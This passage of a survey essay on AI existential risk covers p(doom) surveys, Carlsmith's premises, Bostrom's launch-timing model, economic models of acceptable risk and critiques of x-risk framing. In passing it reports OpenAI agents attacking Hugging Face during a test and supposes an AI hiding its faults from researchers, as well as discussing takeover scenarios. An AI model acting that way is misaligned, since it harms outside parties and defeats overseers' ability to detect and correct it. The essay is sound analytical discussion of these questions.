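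Takeover therefore doesn't imply extinction, though people's survival would then depend on the AI. Those who expect everyone to die should become less confident if experiments showed that models keep some concern for people after intensive training towards unrelated goals, even when harming people would go unnoticed. Better shelters and earlier detection of epidemics would also give them reason to raise their estimate of Q. RAND would have to reconsider if someone described a complete route to extinction that its specialists couldn't fault, or if companies built factories and power stations that machines could run and repair for years without people. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity.

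## What surveys and forecasts say about the probability

Anyone who gives a single probability of catastrophe has to combine judgements about every step of the argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as science and military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power over people would help them.

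| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
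| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to their product. Raising each by ten points, with the last one set at 100%, would give about 13%, while lowering each by ten points would give under 2%. Reviewers who put their own numbers on the same premises reached overall probabilities from far below 1% to above 75%.

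Yudkowsky uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver to show how such calculations can come out too low. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about even odds at each, for an overall chance of 2%. But a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that the forecaster underrated him, so his odds at the later ones should rise. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each of his figures assumes that the earlier premises came true. But people may not adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine a world in which those premises came true. Carlsmith's total also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as misuse. An estimate made this way can also be too high, if the list omits a stage at which people would notice the danger and stop it.

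### What researchers and forecasters answered

Surveys collect many such judgements, though few participants explain how they reached them. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results of that round.

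O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to name their main worry instead of asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its 2026 figures appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for AI safety leaders polled the attendees.

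| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 88 superforecasters, and a group of AI experts | Chance that AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom got this question | Chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16% |
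| University College London | June and July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, 3,718 of whom answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers, some of whom got this question | Same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people at the meeting | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
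| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Chance that AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | Medians: experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% |

Only the first row concerns extinction alone. The question put to the safety leaders didn't mention AI, so nuclear war and pandemics also count. One of those leaders put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and another didn't count a future in which machines rule but human wishes still shape it. People who attend such a meeting have usually decided that the danger is serious enough to devote their careers to, so their median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

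The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, although the mean rose by only two points. The median jumped because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the share of participants who gave at least 10% passed half. That share was about 47% in 2023, counting all the wordings of the question together, and Portfolio reports that it was 51% in 2024. Worry had not grown steadily before then either. On a related question about extremely bad outcomes, the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

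The answers also vary widely, which a median does not show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers from 2023 and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

### How 5% and 3% can both be right

The AI Impacts figure is a probability, while the 3% from University College London is a share of people, so the two can't be compared directly. Some people nevertheless cite the 3% to show that the AI Impacts surveys exaggerate. Suppose 100 researchers each think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity, but 97 of them worry more about fake news, fraud or lost jobs. The AI Impacts survey would report 5%, and the London survey would report 3%.

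The two surveys agree about what worries researchers most. In the London survey, malicious use, misuse and misinformation were the most common concerns, each making up about a tenth of the answers. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

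O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". Their question doesn't fully support this, because someone's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think the others are. O'Donovan's team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and some of those answers may express much the same fear as the 3%. Still, the survey is good evidence that extinction doesn't preoccupy most AI researchers. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

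### Leading questions and missing answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions came from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. A survey that asks about extinction may introduce people to the idea or make it seem more respectable to them.

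The survey's results partly support him. It also asked every participant to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, without singling out extinction. Participants gave extremely bad outcomes 9% on average, compared with 16% when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the five-way question to produce the higher average, because only that question required participants to assume that machines would come to do every task better than humans. But the median was 5% for both questions, so the direct wording seems mainly to have produced more very high answers.

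Grace and colleagues also gave about a quarter of the participants a narrower question, which counted only catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice that for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Describing how the catastrophe would happen apparently made it seem more likely.

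It also matters who replies. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and about 10% of those invited in 2024 did. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the number who started its survey. The 4,260 people in its analysis are about 4% of those it invited. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring but can't show whether worried people were keener to answer than unworried people in the same group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers with high hopes for the field. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its participants.

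Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to an adapted version of the 2023 question.

### Hope and fear in the same answers

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 64% of participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% for extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

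A p(doom) on its own is a poor measure of optimism. A researcher who gives 10% to disaster and 60% to a golden age has the same p(doom) as one who gives 10% to disaster and otherwise expects AI to make little difference.

A survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 found a similar mixture of views, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 10% expected it to be extremely bad. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, but the survey is one of the few taken since the attack on Hugging Face.

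No large survey of researchers seems to have asked how likely an s-risk is. The closest is AI Impacts' question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which gives human extinction as its example and does not separate vast suffering from painless extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents gave similar answers to this question and the ones about extinction or disempowerment, which suggests that most of them were thinking of those outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about deaths would not capture an s-risk that killed nobody. Estimates of the probability of vast suffering therefore come from the small group of people who study it.

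### Four figures of 10%

In the autumn of 2026 the number 10% seemed to come from everywhere, and a reader could easily have taken this for agreement.

Hubinger put the probability of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, in a post described in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

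AI Impacts published its median of 10% in the same month. That figure includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so a person could agree with it and still think Hubinger's estimate is far too high.

A third estimate of 10% came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts spread 100 percentage points of probability over five levels of harm for the next five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the result as a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a level of financial damage that Hurricane Katrina reached in 2005.

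In November, Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human one. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, but price is only a rough sign of ability. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat their training data, which include published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or the like. Someone who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) may therefore mistake an old survey result for a new opinion.

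Some personal estimates are higher, but they differ in time frame and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, Williams's figure would mean about a 33% chance of extinction each year, more than thirty times the roughly 1% a year implied by Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade.

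Journalists can easily get such conditions wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary above it gives the period as "this decade" instead of the next ten years.

Irving gave his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the interviews aren't representative, since it found people through its own contacts and many of them work on safety. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many are.

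### Why experts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers have read. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know least about such ideas.

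This survey result is consistent with two explanations. People who believe in the danger can read it as a sign that the unworried haven't considered the argument, but people who find the argument unconvincing may also stop reading about it, just as most astronomers know little about astrology.

Researchers' views also differ by where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, because they see models before the public does. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, for example, was clear only when it included unreleased models. Or people who expect explosive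 growth may be more likely to join those companies.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The median participant thought every trait at least as likely as not, except taking actions to gain power. Many researchers therefore seem to accept that AI will become very capable but doubt one step of the argument, that it will seek power.

Disagreement about one step can lead to very different totals. An expert who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the third, and lowers that one from 40% to 4%, will get a total of 0.5% instead of 5%. This tenfold difference is about as large as the one between superforecasters and AI experts in 2022.

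Discussion doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks studying and discussing each other's reasons. At the end, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or some comparably terrible outcome in that period at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%, so much of their disagreement was about speed. In the institute's 2026 survey, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates when they had to assume rapid progress in AI.

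### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways of estimating a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from scientific laws, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has comparable laws for how future AI will behave and how governments will respond to it. The third is personal judgement, and they thought governments shouldn't treat a guess as a measurement just because it is written as a percentage.

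A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives each 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is, so even 100 cases would favour the second by only about two and a half to one. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested even this well, because there will never be 100 cases and nobody would survive to score one.

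Other survey answers also suggest that people have no settled opinion. In 2024 AI Impacts' participants expected an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They put the even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2098, even though occupations are made up of tasks. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides the uncertainty that is normal in science. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They say that AI researchers are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that these researchers' predictions are one piece of evidence, not a reliable guide to the truth.

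Defenders of forecasting can reply that some of these judgements are testable, because the same people also predict things that happen soon. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, to the extent that they were based on expecting slow progress. But forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that an AI with that ability won't kill people.

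Governments often don't need an exact figure. Suppose officials would require outside tests of new models if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.1%, but would support a worldwide ban only if it were above 15%. The estimates from every group in the table that gave a probability for this century or beyond, including the superforecasters of 2022, would justify the tests. Only the safety leaders' estimate would justify the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates, so they could accept the tests without believing any of the numbers. Officials who wanted the ban would have to explain why they believed 59 people at a meeting on existential risk rather than the forecasters.

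## How the danger is weighed against the hope

Two people can agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure may think a 90% chance of a cure is worth the risk. Her neighbour, who thinks mainly about the people who might live over the next million years, may think no cure could justify the risk. Better forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whose lives count and how much.

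### Bostrom's rule for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a bold case for taking the risk, considering only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view). About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but the disease will kill her if she does nothing. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

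His simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If that chance never rose with age, the average life would last about 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

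(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people could expect 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer. In terms of life expectancy, his general rule is

x < 1 − (q₀ × L₀)/(q₁ × L₁)

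where L₀ and L₁ are the years people can expect without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are how good those years are. If life afterwards were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 expected years worth about 33 undiscounted ones and 40 worth about 18. The limit then drops to about 44%. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients over eighty as evidence against the view that seventy years is enough for anyone. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

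### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Delaying the launch of advanced AI is like postponing an operation until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's timing model, researchers make the launch safer every year, but people die during the wait.

Say the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and 80% of the time the launch would have saved her, so waiting also loses her about two points. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting the first year gains five points and loses little more than one. The best wait is 9.4 years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once.

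In this model, a long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait for very little added safety.

Individuals differ widely from the average. At a 20% risk, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year loses eight percentage points by waiting a year, while a healthy 20-year-old loses less than a tenth of a point. Both gain two points from a safer launch. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that a society that prioritized the worst off would wait less. This assumes that everyone gets the new medicine, since a poor person who couldn't afford it would share the danger without the benefit.

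Bostrom thinks safety will improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year. A pause of about sixteen months would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. Another year would remove only half a point more, and 2.5% of people would die during it. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full release. Amodei argues for a late slowdown for much the same reason.

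The advice depends on that burst of safety progress, which is a guess, and on the system doing no harm during the pause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an unreleased system can already hurt people outside the laboratory. A more capable one might hide its faults from the researchers. Bostrom considers a version in which developers use test results to decide whether to launch or wait. In one scenario, this lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

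Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. AI development could move to militaries or to less careful countries. Computer chips could keep improving during a ban, causing AI to advance suddenly when the ban ended. The ban could also become permanent. He is more favourable to the leading company using its lead to pause, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. But he thought the lead, whoever had it, was only a few months.

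### People who don't exist yet

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. On that view, delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting about that long. In the 2026 model, with the risk at 20%, the same one-point reduction justifies waiting about six months.

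Bostrom hasn't rejected the older argument. He leaves the impersonal view for future work that, he says, "might never get done". He told critics in a reply below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", where competing theories share influence.

Even modest concern for future people changes his results a great deal. One reader rebuilt the timing model and assumed people would give up 10% of their best possible life expectancy to make things safer for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live about 1,008 years.

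The commenters also argued about how much people care about the future. One predicted that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to lead a happy life. Another replied that people are having fewer children, and cited a survey in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Neither point shows that people put future generations first, but the reader's calculation requires only that people care enough about them to give up a tenth of a very long life.

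### Objections to the gamble

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. His rule therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. About 7.8 billion of eight billion people would die so that 240 million could live for 1,400 years. Under the rule, this is a slight improvement, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years and people now have 40 years left.

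Most people would call that mass murder. Equal odds make a lottery fair without making it voluntary, which weakens the possible defence that everyone gets the same favourable bet because nobody knows in advance who will survive. The rule also leaves out the fact that 240 million survivors could rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. That difference matters to anyone who cares about future generations.

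The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself room to say that he was only exploring one moral view. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

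Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion. He said a patient can make her own decision and still want someone to work out the odds, and the same analysis could inform whoever decides about AI. That is reasonable, but the comparison with surgery is awkward for him because a surgeon operates only on patients who agree. Even a majority vote would let some people risk the lives of others. A ban would also bind people who hadn't agreed to it, including dying patients willing to take the risk. But it would leave them with the illness they already had, whereas launching the AI could kill healthy people who had refused.

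Jan Kulveit objected that, besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that although people's love for their children is a reason to wait, their love for their parents is a reason to hurry. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had put off.

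The objection that there are safer routes to a longer life holds even for someone who cares only about people alive now. Bostrom's 97% limit assumes that people would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If ordinary research could raise that to 400 years, the limit would fall to 71%, and at 1,000 years it would be 29%. Commenters suggested research on ageing and cryonics, which is preserving the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonics may well fail, but the only people it puts at risk have already died.

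Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or research on ageing would justify a longer wait. He notes that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also models a sharp fall in death rates once AGI is ready but not yet released. In one scenario with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, although his case for hurrying depends on it.

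### How much risk wealth is worth

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of killing everyone.

Suppose an AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. They may now value it at six times. As they get richer, extra goods add less to their lives and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Once it passes ten, running the AI is no longer worthwhile.

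The speed of that rise depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists often describe this with the formula

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where c is consumption, u is well-being, and a higher θ (theta) means that extra wealth loses its value faster. At θ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. With the figures above, the planner would then run the AI for 40 years, making people about 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. At θ = 2 the planner would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because the choice is then between lives and lives, as it is for Bostrom.

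Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a one-time risk that everyone dies as soon as AI takes over. If people survive, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With a 3% discount rate, the highest risk worth taking is about 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and 0.001% at θ = 2.

The limit falls so steeply because, when θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). At θ = 1.5 the ceiling is 2, and people today are at about 1.99 in this model. Unlimited wealth could add only about 0.01, while extinction would take away the whole 1.99. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 realistic, so they conclude that a planner acting for everyone would usually refuse such an AI unless it was almost completely safe.

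Their starting level of consumption exaggerates this result. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, which they describe as subsistence. If subsistence takes $500 a year, the average person would have to spend more than $23 million a year. With consumption at a more believable 100 times subsistence, the limit at θ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 6%. That is still far below Bostrom's 97%, largely because their main calculation leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives.

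The discount rate also has strange effects. At θ = 1, the planner would accept humanity's certain extinction in return for faster growth, as long as extinction came at least 42 years after AI took over.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much it would be worth paying to make AI safe. Even at θ = 1, where their planner is fairly willing to gamble, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever. In an economy growing by 30% a year, giving up that much would leave consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. They contrast this sum with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Their case for spending much more on safety is stronger than their case for exact limits, because it doesn't require θ to be above 1.

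### One set of probabilities, four standards

These models mostly compare good lives with death. Adding vast suffering and machine successors to the comparison creates more disagreement, even among people who accept the same forecast. In one invented example, waiting thirty years halves the risk of extinction but raises the chance of vast suffering from 1% to 2%, because nearly successful alignment could produce an AI that understands what people value but gets it slightly wrong.

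| Outcome | Launch now | Wait 30 years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Vast suffering | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Transcendence | 59% | 68% | 0% |
| Ordinary future | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The person-affecting standard counts years of good life for people alive now, using Bostrom's figures of 1,400 and 40 years, and treats vast suffering as 1,400 years of life as bad as the good life is good. The impersonal standard gives transcendence 100 points and an ordinary future 1, because far fewer people would live in an ordinary future. The suffering-focused standard uses the same scale but counts suffering a hundred times as heavily.

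The successionist in this example values intelligence for its own sake. After human extinction, brilliant machines without feelings spread through space. He rates this outcome at 100, while the other people in the example rate it at 0. He rates transcendence at only 80, because people would hold the machines back.

| Standard | Extinction | Vast suffering | Transcendence | Ordinary future | Launch now | Wait 30 years | Never launch |
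|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting (years) | 0 | −1,400 | 1,400 | 40 | **820** | 461 | 40 |
| Impersonal | 0 | −100 | 100 | 1 | 58.2 | **66.2** | 1 |
| Suffering-focused | 0 | −10,000 | 100 | 1 | −40.8 | −131.8 | **1** |
| Successionist | 100 | −100 | 80 | 1 | **66.4** | 62.6 | 1 |

Each result is the sum of the outcomes' values multiplied by their probabilities. Under the impersonal standard, launching now scores 0.59 × 100 + 0.20 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 58.2. Under the person-affecting standard, waiting scores lower than launching now because only about 47% of today's people would still be alive after thirty years. The rows use different scales, so results can be compared only within a row.

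The best choice on each standard is in bold. Someone who wants to live longer and the successionist would both launch now, although the successionist hopes for the extinction that the other fears. Waiting is best on the impersonal standard, and never launching is best on the suffering-focused one. Waiting is the worst choice on the suffering-focused standard because it adds one percentage point to the chance of vast suffering. If that chance stayed at 1%, waiting would be better than launching now on this standard, though never launching would still be best.

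Small changes in values can also reverse the ranking. If suffering counted less than about 58 times as much as happiness, rather than 100 times, launching now would beat never launching. If the machines that replaced people had happy lives worth 80 points, launching now would tie with waiting on the impersonal standard, at 74.2 points each.

Making extinction less likely and transcendence more likely would please everyone here except the successionist, who would prefer machines to replace humans. All four would gain if researchers found a way to make vast suffering less likely without changing the chance of extinction.

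## Whether the framing distracts, promotes or brings about what it describes

Some critics say that talk of AI bringing extinction or transcendence draws attention away from damage AI is already doing. Others say it advertises AI companies' products, or repeats an old religious hope in scientific language. A newer worry is that AI systems might learn to misbehave by reading about AI systems that misbehave. People who weigh extinction against transcendence usually assume that talking about such outcomes does no harm.

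### Attention to present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such critics cite present dangers such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords, which considered fears for human existence exaggerated but didn't rule out a catastrophe. The paper also criticizes wealthy countries for trying to reduce future suffering while ignoring actual suffering in poorer ones.

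Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news about AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

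The headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

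This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a legislature has limited time. If a committee moved three of its ten yearly AI hearings from discrimination to extinction, discrimination would get less time even if every member remained as worried about it as before. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, so they can't show how years of such coverage affect journalists, legislators or funders.

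The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the result by treating it as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Company policies may be better evidence for the critics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Black racism and AI safety, argues that concern with catastrophe has shaped the frameworks that set out when AI companies must act on a risk, and that these frameworks leave out other harms. This shows what the frameworks cover, but the companies may deal with discrimination under other rules. To show distraction, critics would need evidence that money or staff moved from work on discrimination to work on catastrophe.

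The philosopher Huw Price (2024) thinks *Nature* ignored a basic rule of safety. He argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times higher, though a risk per flight isn't really comparable to a risk over most of a century.

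Price's rule explains why extinction deserves some attention, but it doesn't settle whose budget should fund that work. He would prefer one community to work on both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about AI now may limit what people can do later. Some measures would serve both groups. For example, an outside auditor with access to a model could test it for racial bias and for hacking skill.

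### Whether warnings change minds

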